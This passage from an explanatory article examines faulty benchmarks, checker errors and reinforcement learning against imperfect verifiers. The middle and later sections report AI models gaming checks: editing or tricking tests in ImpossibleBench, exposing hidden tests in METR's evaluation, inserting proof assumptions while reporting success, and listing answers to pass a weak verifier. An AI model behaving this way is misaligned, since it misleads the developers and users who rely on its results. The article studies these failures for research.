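A benchmark with exact answers turned out to have a similar problem, so vague issue descriptions can't be the whole explanation. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a checker decides whether the answer is correct.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

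If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, the checker rejects every model that solves the problem correctly and accepts only a model that makes the same mistake. Such errors can survive expert vetting because answers take so long to check. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports critical issues in over 25.7% of the tasks across 168 benchmarks in nine fields, which suggests that faults are common elsewhere too. An AI agent produced these counts, though experts reviewed some of its findings.

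### Who counted the faults

OpenAI carried out three of these reviews, and its own models compete on the scores. In 2024 and February 2026 it looked mainly for tests that were too strict, which make its models look worse. Withdrawing support for Pro also suited the company. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis's ranking, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

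But the Purdue researchers Aggarwal and Hu, who have no such interest, flagged an even larger share of Pro's tasks. Their work isn't fully independent of OpenAI's, since they checked their method partly against its 2024 labels and used one of its models as a judge. Academic researchers also have a different incentive to find faults, because a tool for detecting them looks more useful when it finds many.

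Epoch had an incentive to understate the number of errors in FrontierMath, since it was reporting on its own product. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but that doesn't give Epoch an obvious reason to exaggerate the number.

### Do training tasks have the same faults?

Developers also train models on tasks like these, and researchers have audited some of the public collections. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-Gym, which was built from GitHub in much the same way as SWE-bench. Models from two companies compared each condition in the tests with the issue. If either model flagged a condition as possibly too strict, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue. The researchers counted a fault only if the tests rejected a fix that the models rated as reasonable.

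Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were judged to have faulty tests or descriptions. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to the description of one task raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also classed 26.1% of 1,854 different passing patches as wrong, and 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch had at least one wrong one. Both rates may be somewhat high. When two of the researchers checked small samples without knowing the verdicts, they agreed that 33 of 45 suspicious conditions went beyond the issue. Of 15 patches classed as wrong, one researcher confirmed 10 and the other confirmed 12.

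Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, audited 17,861 tasks from three other public training sets. All had passed the usual check, in which the old code fails the tests and the developer's fix passes them. An AI agent rejected 52.5% of the tasks because the tests did not match the issue. In 30.0% of all 17,861 tasks, a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward.

About half of the coding tasks taken from GitHub seem to be faulty before filtering. This is close to the 61.1% that OpenAI's reviewers flagged for unfair tests in the original SWE-bench, and about twice the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu flagged in SWE-bench Verified.

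AI companies also train on private tasks, and none appears to have published an error rate for them. If a company collects tasks from GitHub and applies only the usual check, a reasonable guess is that half are faulty. It could lower that rate by writing descriptions and tests together, or by having models audit the tasks, which OpenAI says has become much easier. Human review takes about an hour and costs about $100 per task, according to figures in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), so reviewing 100,000 tasks would cost about $10 million. Many overly strict tests got into Verified even though three people reviewed each task.

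Some developers drop training tasks that the model never solves. This removes many tests that are too strict but few that are too weak, because a weak test makes its task easier to pass.

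## What changes when an optimizer, rather than a colleague, reads the specification?

The tests in SWE-bench and SWE-Gym came from working software projects whose developers had found them good enough. But those developers also relied on knowing what each change was for. If programmers often use that knowledge to fill gaps in a specification, many gaps never become bugs, and counts of bugs in finished software understate how often specifications are wrong. An optimizer isn't rewarded for filling those gaps, so it would expose errors that people had been correcting without comment.

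### When people fill the gap

The best support for this idea comes from audits that looked at specifications directly. Goldweber and colleagues found ten errors in verified systems. Five were in specifications whose code appeared to be correct, so a count of software failures would not have included them.

Nobody has measured how many specification errors people repair in this way, because a programmer who does the sensible thing leaves no record of it. The defect counts therefore understate the number of specification errors by an unknown amount.

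Knowing a specification's purpose isn't always enough to fulfill it, as it wasn't for the Mars Polar Lander's programmers. People may also stop working once they pass the check. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 faulty programs from a first-year programming course at the University of California, Davis. The students had clear written requirements for six small tasks, such as finding the median of three numbers. They could submit as often as they liked, and an automatic grader reported how many of the instructor's hidden tests each submission passed. Their grade was proportional to that number.

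The researchers then ran the students' corrected programs on a second set of tests that neither the students nor the grader had used. Some programs that passed every test in the first set failed some in the second. The students couldn't see the tests, so they could hardly have written code to fit particular ones. More likely, they stopped looking for mistakes once the grader reported a full score. They were beginners, and experienced programmers might have done better. Still, to read a specification cooperatively, an implementer seems to need to know its purpose and have some reason to care about it beyond passing the check.

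### Compilers and undefined behaviour

Software engineers dealt with optimizers that exploit gaps in a specification long before language models existed. One example is the C compiler, which tries to make programs run fast while following its specification, the C standard. The standard leaves some cases undefined, such as division by zero, meaning it places no requirement on the result.

*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) describes what compilers do with this freedom. Suppose a program is about to write data into a block of memory. The programmer worries that the data's length could be so large that adding it to the block's starting address wraps around to a small number, so she writes a check that stops the program if the sum is less than the starting address. But the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so the compiler gcc can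 assume it never happens. Under that assumption, the sum is never less than the starting address, so gcc deletes the check. An attacker can then supply the length that the programmer was worried about. The researchers found similar checks in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter.

A colleague translating the program by hand would see what the check was for and keep it. The compiler's output is still correct by the standard. Compiler writers argue that the code is broken and that the programmer should fix it. They also have a good reason to want this freedom, because defining every case would force the compiler to add instructions that slow programs down. The standards committee chose to trust programmers never to write undefined code. In Jackson's terms, that is an environment assumption, and it is often false. Wang and colleagues estimated that 40% of the 8,575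 packages containing C or C++ code in one release of the Debian operating system included code that a compiler could legally discard in this way. Their tool for finding such code led developers to confirm and fix 160 bugs.

The problem grew as optimizers improved. When successive versions of gcc compiled the same six safety checks of this kind, the 2001 version deleted one, the 2006 version two, the 2007 version three and the 2013 version five.

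Compilers are a mild case, because people wrote each of their optimizations and decided that the specification allowed it. When a search tries changes at random, no person writes each change or makes that judgment about it.

### Repair tools that deleted the problem

Automated program repair is a search of that kind. The tool receives a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails, then tries changes until every test passes. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, deletes pieces of code or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, and builds on the changes that pass the most tests. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

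In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found correct patches for only two of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 supposedly fixed defects, no patch produced the right outputs on the tests. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a program could print the wrong answer, or nothing, and pass.

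Of the 110 patches that did produce the right outputs on the tests, 104 had the same effect as a single edit that removed functionality, such as deleting a block of code or making a function return early. Some of these edits removed checks, which introduced new security flaws. To show how little the search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three defects, one more than GenProg.

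The human developers had worked with much the same test suites, and their patches were typically correct. This is the closest the older literature comes to a controlled comparison of how people and optimizers read a specification. Qi and colleagues concluded that tests suitable for human developers may not suit automated tools, which have less context.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because correct patches were very rare among the changes GenProg could make, while deletions that happened to pass the tests were common. When the researchers repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches at all.

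Smith and colleagues ran GenProg and a similar tool on their student programs and judged the patches by the second set of tests. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. Patches were better when the tests guiding the search covered more of the program, and when a person had written them from the requirements. The tools did no worse than the students on these tiny programs. Much of the gap between human and machine in Qi's study may therefore exist because the humans were professionals who knew their own projects.

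### Controllers that make their own excuses

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a specification in logic and a tool builds a circuit or controller that provably meets it, without a human implementer. The specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system guarantees the following".

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a controller must grant a client's requests. The specification assumes that the client will keep making requests forever, but never repeat one before the controller has granted it. Under these assumptions, the controller must grant every request one step later.

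A controller that never grants anything meets this specification. After the client's first request goes ungranted, sending another breaks the rule against repeating a request, and sending none breaks the assumption that requests will continue. Either way the assumptions are false, so the specification requires nothing of the controller. In the vacuous specifications that hardware engineers found, the condition could never hold, whereas here it could hold if the controller didn't prevent it.

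Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by working hard, or by injuring one of his own players near the end.

According to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), widely used synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that break their own assumptions. Maoz and Ringert, in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that many allowed this. The opposite mistake, writing a specification so strong that nothing can satisfy it, is easier to notice because the tool reports that no implementation exists, as *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) points out.

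Researchers tried to fix this by writing down what a cooperative engineer would do anyway. Bloem and colleagues propose that, besides being correct, a system should do its best when the assumptions fail, keep trying even when it can't guarantee success, and help the environment to meet the assumptions. For example, an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals should keep serving planes when a 100th arrives, although its specification would permit it to stop. Every existing method they reviewed fell short of at least one of these goals. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert later showed how to build controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions. This closes one loophole, but engineers had to notice and describe it first.

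### Why the same flaw does more harm on hard tasks

Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever passes, but it starts from a model that produces both good and bad attempts. A simple calculation shows why the starting mix matters.

Suppose each attempt at a task is correct, fails, or uses a shortcut that the checker wrongly accepts. Because correct attempts and shortcuts both pass, training makes them more likely by the same factor relative to failures. Their ratio therefore stays the same while the failures disappear. If a share *c* of attempts is correct before training and a share *s* uses the shortcut, shortcuts end up as *s* / (*c* + *s*) of all attempts.

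Take two tasks whose checkers have the same flaw, and suppose that 1% of the first attempts at each use the shortcut. On the easier task, 20% of the first attempts are correct. On the harder one, only 0.1% are:

| Task and stage of training | Correct | Shortcut | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, before training | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Easier task, odds of passing up 100 times | 91.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
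| Easier task, in the limit | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Harder task, before training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Harder task, odds of passing up 100 times | 4.8% | 47.9% | 47.3% |
| Harder task, in the limit | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |

In the limit, shortcuts make up 1 in 21 attempts on the easier task and 10 in 11 on the harder one. A developer who watches only the pass rate will see both tasks approach 100%. The harder task will look like the greater success because its pass rate started at about 1%.

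GenProg's results resemble the harder task. It had no training in this sense, but correct patches were so rare among the changes it could make that almost every patch that passed was a shortcut. A false accept that would be a minor problem on an easy task can therefore determine the outcome on a hard one. Developers have most reason to train on hard tasks, because a model has little left to learn from tasks it already solves.

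The calculation is incomplete because it treats each task separately, whereas training on every task changes the same model. What the model learns on easier tasks may raise its share of correct attempts on the harder one before it comes to rely on the shortcut. A habit of taking shortcuts may also spread between tasks, a possibility researchers have tested by training models against faulty checkers.

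Chance also matters, because training can reinforce only the attempts that the model makes. In 100 attempts at the harder task, the model has about a 63% chance of using the shortcut at least once, but less than a 10% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Training would then often reinforce the shortcut before the model had produced a correct answer. A short trick may also be easier to learn than a long solution, which would break the assumption that both grow at the same rate. Developers try to counteract these effects by watching for shortcuts, penalising the ones they find and repairing the checker.

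The most important assumption may be that the model takes the shortcut equally often on both tasks, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Do language models read like colleagues?

GenProg and the synthesis tools had only the tests or formulas as information about what people wanted. A language model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, including code, comments and arguments about bugs. If someone asks a current model to sort a list and checks only that the output is in order, it will almost certainly sort the list. Reinforcement learning is still an optimizer, but it starts with a model that often interprets requests as they were intended, so *s* could be very small.

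Lahiri is more sceptical, and argues that a human developer resolves an ambiguous request through conversation and knowledge of the field, while a language model matches patterns from its training data without access to what this particular user means. The two views are compatible on most requests, because users normally intend the usual meaning, but they differ when a check conflicts with the evident purpose of the task.

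Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created that conflict on purpose. They took coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and had a model alter the tests so that no correct program could pass. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers for the same input. The agents could read and edit the tests, and the main instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. The results for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, varied enormously:

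| Tasks | Conditions | Impossible tasks GPT-5 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| Contest problems, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
| Contest problems, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
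| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions and an option to stop and call a human | 9% |

Some of these passes may be good-faith attempts to do what was wanted. A programmer who finds that one test disagrees with the description might reasonably conclude that the test is the more exact statement of what its author wanted. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed an altered test that gave precedence to an outdated option name, and explained that this preserved compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

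That excuse doesn't apply to conflicting tests, since no author can want two different answers to the same question. A model can pass those only by editing the tests or using a trick. GPT-5 once passed both tests by wrapping a value in an object programmed to count as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how many times the tests had called its function and changed the answer on the second call.

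On the contest problems, a prompt telling GPT-5 to look for flawed tests and stop reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%, which suggests that it could recognise the conflict when it had a reason to look. GenProg could not have done this under any instructions. Giving GPT-5 the option to call a human also helped. Without that option, the experiment kept returning failed submissions for another try, and an agent that saw the problem had no good way to end the exchange, whereas a human colleague can normally ask a question. But the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% of the conflicting contest problems under the strict prompt.

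These models can therefore read specifications cooperatively, but they don't do so reliably. Training has some influence, since the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In general, though, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models cheated at higher rates.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found the same behaviour in ordinary testing, where nobody had made the tasks impossible. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

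In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

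METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure, which counts every attempt the checker accepted as a success, is probably the most misleading of the three. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

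The two studies give conflicting evidence about cheating on hard tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand a difficult codebase even to cheat in it. But when METR discarded cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its long tasks, which implies that every attempt at those tasks involved cheating.

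Both results can fit the calculation, because the outcome depends on how common shortcuts are relative to correct solutions. In the example, correct attempts are 200 times rarer on the harder task, so shortcuts would also have to be 200 times rarer to keep their final share at 5%. If they were only ten times rarer, they would make up about half of all passing attempts. *ImpossibleBench* can't provide this comparison because its altered tasks have no correct solutions.

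Agents have also found ways around proof tools. According to Vaughan's blog post *The Prover Is the Judge*, about a 2026 paper by Tobias Philipp, a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software that had to pass machine-checked proofs. When the agent couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted statements that told the proof tool to assume them, and reported success. Philipp responded by explicitly banning such statements. The agent also made errors that look like misreadings. In one, it put two fields in the wrong order when calculating an encryption key, and the proof succeeded because the contract contained the same mistake. A developer who sees only that the proof passed can't tell a trick from a mistake, and training would reward both.

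### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long studied specifications whose readers have interests of their own. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward in reinforcement learning to a commercial contract, which sets what one party will receive for what it does. Its example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the parties wouldn't want it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

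Contracts omit such terms for several reasons. The parties can't foresee every event, and writing down the ones they can foresee takes time. Some conditions are useless because no court could verify them. Parties sometimes leave a matter open deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels in reward design for most of these reasons, and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. The program learned to collect points by circling the same targets and never finished the race.

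Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and trade customs supply implied terms, such as that peas should be fit to eat, and because a supplier who exploits the wording may lose customers. The same people who fill gaps for a colleague will exploit a loophole if the money is good and nobody enforces the contract's purpose. This fits the evidence from human programmers better than a simple contrast between people and machines, since the grades of Smith's students depended only on the tests.

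Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that AI has one advantage over a supplier, who has his own interests from the start, because an AI system and its designer in principle share a single goal, which the designer sets. But the system learns from the reward as written, so when that reward differs from what the designer wants, the two in effect pursue different goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI that can connect a stated reward with the norms around it, as people do with contracts.

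Language models have since learned a great deal about those norms from text, and GPT-5's behaviour under strict instructions shows that such knowledge can affect what a model does. But during training, an attempt that passes the check gets full reward even if it violates an unwritten term, while one that respects the term but fails the check gets nothing. A judge in a contract dispute can read a missing term into the agreement afterwards. In training, the developer would have to do this by examining attempts that have already passed.

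## What happens when models are trained against checkers that contain errors?

Researchers have tested the effect of checker errors by training a model against a checker with known errors and measuring its progress with a better checker not used in training. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers, most of them on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for training on automatic checks. They concluded that the number of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow training down, but when one kind of wrong answer reliably passes, the model can stop improving or even lose abilities it already had.

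### Random errors and the reward gap

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a checker's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the task or the answer, such as the answer's format. A model can't learn to cause random errors, so it can only learn that right answers get higher rewards on average, if they do.

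How much more they earn depends on two error rates. If the checker rejects a share *r* of right answers, a right answer earns 1 − *r* on average. If it accepts a share *a* of wrong answers, a wrong answer earns *a* on average. The difference is

gap = 1 − *a* − *r*

Gupta and Joshi cite a model that graded answers to mathematics problems, accepting 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of the right ones. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, right answers earned 0.838 on average and wrong ones 0.336. The difference, 0.502, is about half of what a perfect checker would give.

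Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the gap implies for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO has the model make a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If *p* is the share of attempts that are wrong, it changes over time according to

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* × (gap / *σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here *η* sets the speed of training and *σ* measures how much rewards vary within a group. If the gap is positive, *p* falls towards zero, so checker errors delay learning without preventing it. If the gap is zero, nothing changes, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. The equation also shows that training can't help with a task the model never solves, because the right-hand side is zero when *p* is 1.

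Rad and colleagues checked this by adding artificial errors to the tests while training a small model to write Python. As predicted, training switched from improving the model to harming it as the gap passed zero. But a delay in improvement still matters if the developer can't afford to train for longer. Gupta and Joshi report that a run with a perfect checker scored 20.8 in this experiment, while runs with a gap of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

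### How much noise training can survive

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) present the most encouraging evidence in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. In a chosen share of groups, they swapped all passes and failures. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. If 20% of groups are reversed, the net push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal size, which is also the gap that the formula gives.

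After training with correct test results, the model's programs passed 89.0% of the tests on average, up from 48.7% before. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered this average by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. At 40%, it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the small losses, since at 20% the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

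Other studies found similar tolerance in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and still raised a Qwen model's score on a standard test from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. When they reversed 50%, which makes the gap zero, the model learned nothing. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, although its gap of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

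The formula also treats all random errors with the same rates alike, but how they fall within a group matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of results attempt by attempt instead of group by group, the best score fell by 3.6 points. Reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it by 4.6 points. The gap was 0.8 in every case. Each of these two score drops comes from only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem with reversed results on one occasion usually had correct results on the next. Most real training differs because a faulty test suite, like those in about half of the coding tasks taken from GitHub, gives the same wrong results every time. If the suite rejects every correct fix and accepts a shortcut, the gap for that task is negative, even if the average across tasks is good.

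Zhu and Kang studied a persistent error of this kind by replacing the reference answers to mathematics questions with wrong answers the model itself had produced. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were meant to be. Zhu and Kang describe noisy data as destructive, while Plesner's paper calls an imperfect checker good enough. Much of this disagreement comes from their having studied different kinds of error.

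Model graders also make systematic mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet a checker that randomly reverses 20% of results is only 80% accurate, and training with one lowered the score of Plesner's model by about a point. The tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that developers can't judge whether a checker is good enough from its accuracy alone.

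### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues directly compared random and systematic checker errors. They trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers, where a computer can always calculate the true answer, and built a different error into the checker for each run. The percentages below come from Gupta and Joshi's summary.

| Error in the checker | Effect on the share of correct answers |
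|---|---|
| None | Rose to 85.6% |
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stopped rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Stopped at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming term | Fell to 0.6% |

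Systematic false rejects did limited damage because the model could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Of the two models trained against it, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the program that detected the language. Both then improved, although much later than usual. False rejects do more harm when the model can't avoid them. For example, a model can't learn a subject from a checker that rejects every answer in that subject.

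False accepts did more damage because they rewarded wrong answers that the model could learn to give. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every attempt passed by about step 50 of 500. GRPO updates the model using differences in reward among attempts at the same problem, so it can't improve the model further once every attempt passes.

The two words had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. It mostly put the polite word in front of otherwise normal working. The programming term led it to write code and then make up the output, and the training reinforced that habit. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. When a phrase tended to appear in wrong answers, training collapsed if the phrase was common at the start, and the model dropped the phrase if it was rare.

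A checker with a lower error rate can still lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of answers the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer false accepts at the start, but both models ended up worse, probably because the rewards now pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a correct checker for one step in ten allowed the stalled runs to progress, though slowly. Preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

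Egashira's team planted these errors, but models also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model graded answers to math problems. Performance collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the answers the grader wrongly accepted were empty.

### Learning to list the answers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker that was too weak. Each task describes some trains, including which of them go east. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the task, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, much as a program can pass a test by storing the expected output.

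To detect such lists, the researchers rechecked each answer after renaming the trains and cars, which breaks a list but not a genuine rule. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model identically, except that one used the original checker and the other used the renaming check. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored about the same on both checks. After that, its score on the original checker kept rising while its score on the renaming check levelled off. By step 500, the difference was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. The second copy showed almost no difference throughout.

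This is good evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, although it comes from one run of each kind. The evidence from finished models is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano used such shortcuts on 368 of 1,000 tasks and the full GPT-5 on 4, while older models such as GPT-4o used none. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two open models that were definitely trained this way also used no shortcuts, though a successor with more reinforcement learning used 13.

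### Why some shortcuts spread and others fade

Training against a faulty checker does not always make false accepts more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied faults that test suites already had. They found that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), Li, Pandey and Chen report that the trained model's wrong programs seem to be ones the untrained model already wrote. By contrast, Khalifa and colleagues found that training could greatly amplify cheating that a model had learned from a few earlier examples.

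Li and colleagues looked for an explanation using a model so small that they could calculate every probability exactly. The model had to give a two-digit answer to each of 64 multiplication questions. On each question the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every question, and in others many or all questions shared the same one. The checker's overall error rate was the same either way.

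The earlier shortcut calculation assumed that right answers and accepted wrong ones grow at the same rate. Ordinary training steps instead favour whichever passing answer is already more common on a question, but that effect doesn't depend on how many questions share the wrong answer. Sharing matters because a model uses the same adjustable values for every question. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one question, training makes that answer more likely on all of them, and a rejection makes it less likely on all of them. Roughly, a wrong answer spreads if its pass rate, across all the questions on which the model gives it, is higher than the average pass rate of the model's attempts. Since that average rises as the model improves, a wrong answer can spread early in training and fade later. Li and colleagues stress that this is only one of several effects on the model.

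Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the model's passing attempts. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one question. When the same wrong answer passed on every question, the share ended at 16.0%, a change within the margin of error, but it rose by 60 percentage points with training steps three times as large. When the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered, and the share fell by about 9 points even when every question shared the same one.

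They also compared two repairs that removed the same number of false accepts from a checker. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every question, and the other removed wrong answers that were each accepted on only one question. Removing the shared answer left the model 8 points more accurate than the other repair did, or 38 points with the larger steps. The checker's score was at least 97% after either repair, so a developer watching only that score would not have noticed the difference.

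This could explain why the studies of real models conflict. Weak tests differ from task to task, while tampering with the test file, the shortcut in Khalifa's study, works on every task. Li and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. Their model had about 100,000 adjustable values and only multiplied single digits, and nobody has measured how often checkers accept the same error across different tasks in the training of a large language model.

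Learned shortcuts may also affect behaviour outside the tasks where they earn reward. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking learned in a company's real training spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Rubrics and the models that apply them

When developers train with rubrics, both the criteria and the grader can be faulty. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A second model, either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), graded each answer against a rubric. A panel of three leading models from different companies served as the reference but did not influence training.

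Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the grader had just started giving credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They also had the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing the rubric.

| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
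| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, medical (scale of 1 to 7) | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, science (scale of 1 to 7) | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

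Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger grader reduces this kind of exploitation without removing it. The rising rejection rates are clear evidence of exploitation under the weak grader, but some of the steady 15–28% under the strong one may be ordinary grading error. A grader's random slips can turn a "not met" into a "met", and these would show up among the new credits even if the model had learned nothing.

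The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), when it implied a point without stating it (35%), or when it covered a related point or the general topic (29%).

The last two rows of the table show a problem that better grading didn't solve. On the medical questions, with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In the rubrics the researchers examined, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and 8.6% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something. Like many human specifications, the rubrics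 were too weak because it is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong.

The panel consists of models too, so it may share some of the graders' blind spots, although it agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. The researchers ran each configuration only once. They also didn't test whether adding criteria about errors to the rubrics would help, so the link between the missing criteria and the worse answers is only a correlation.

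### Disagreements that remain

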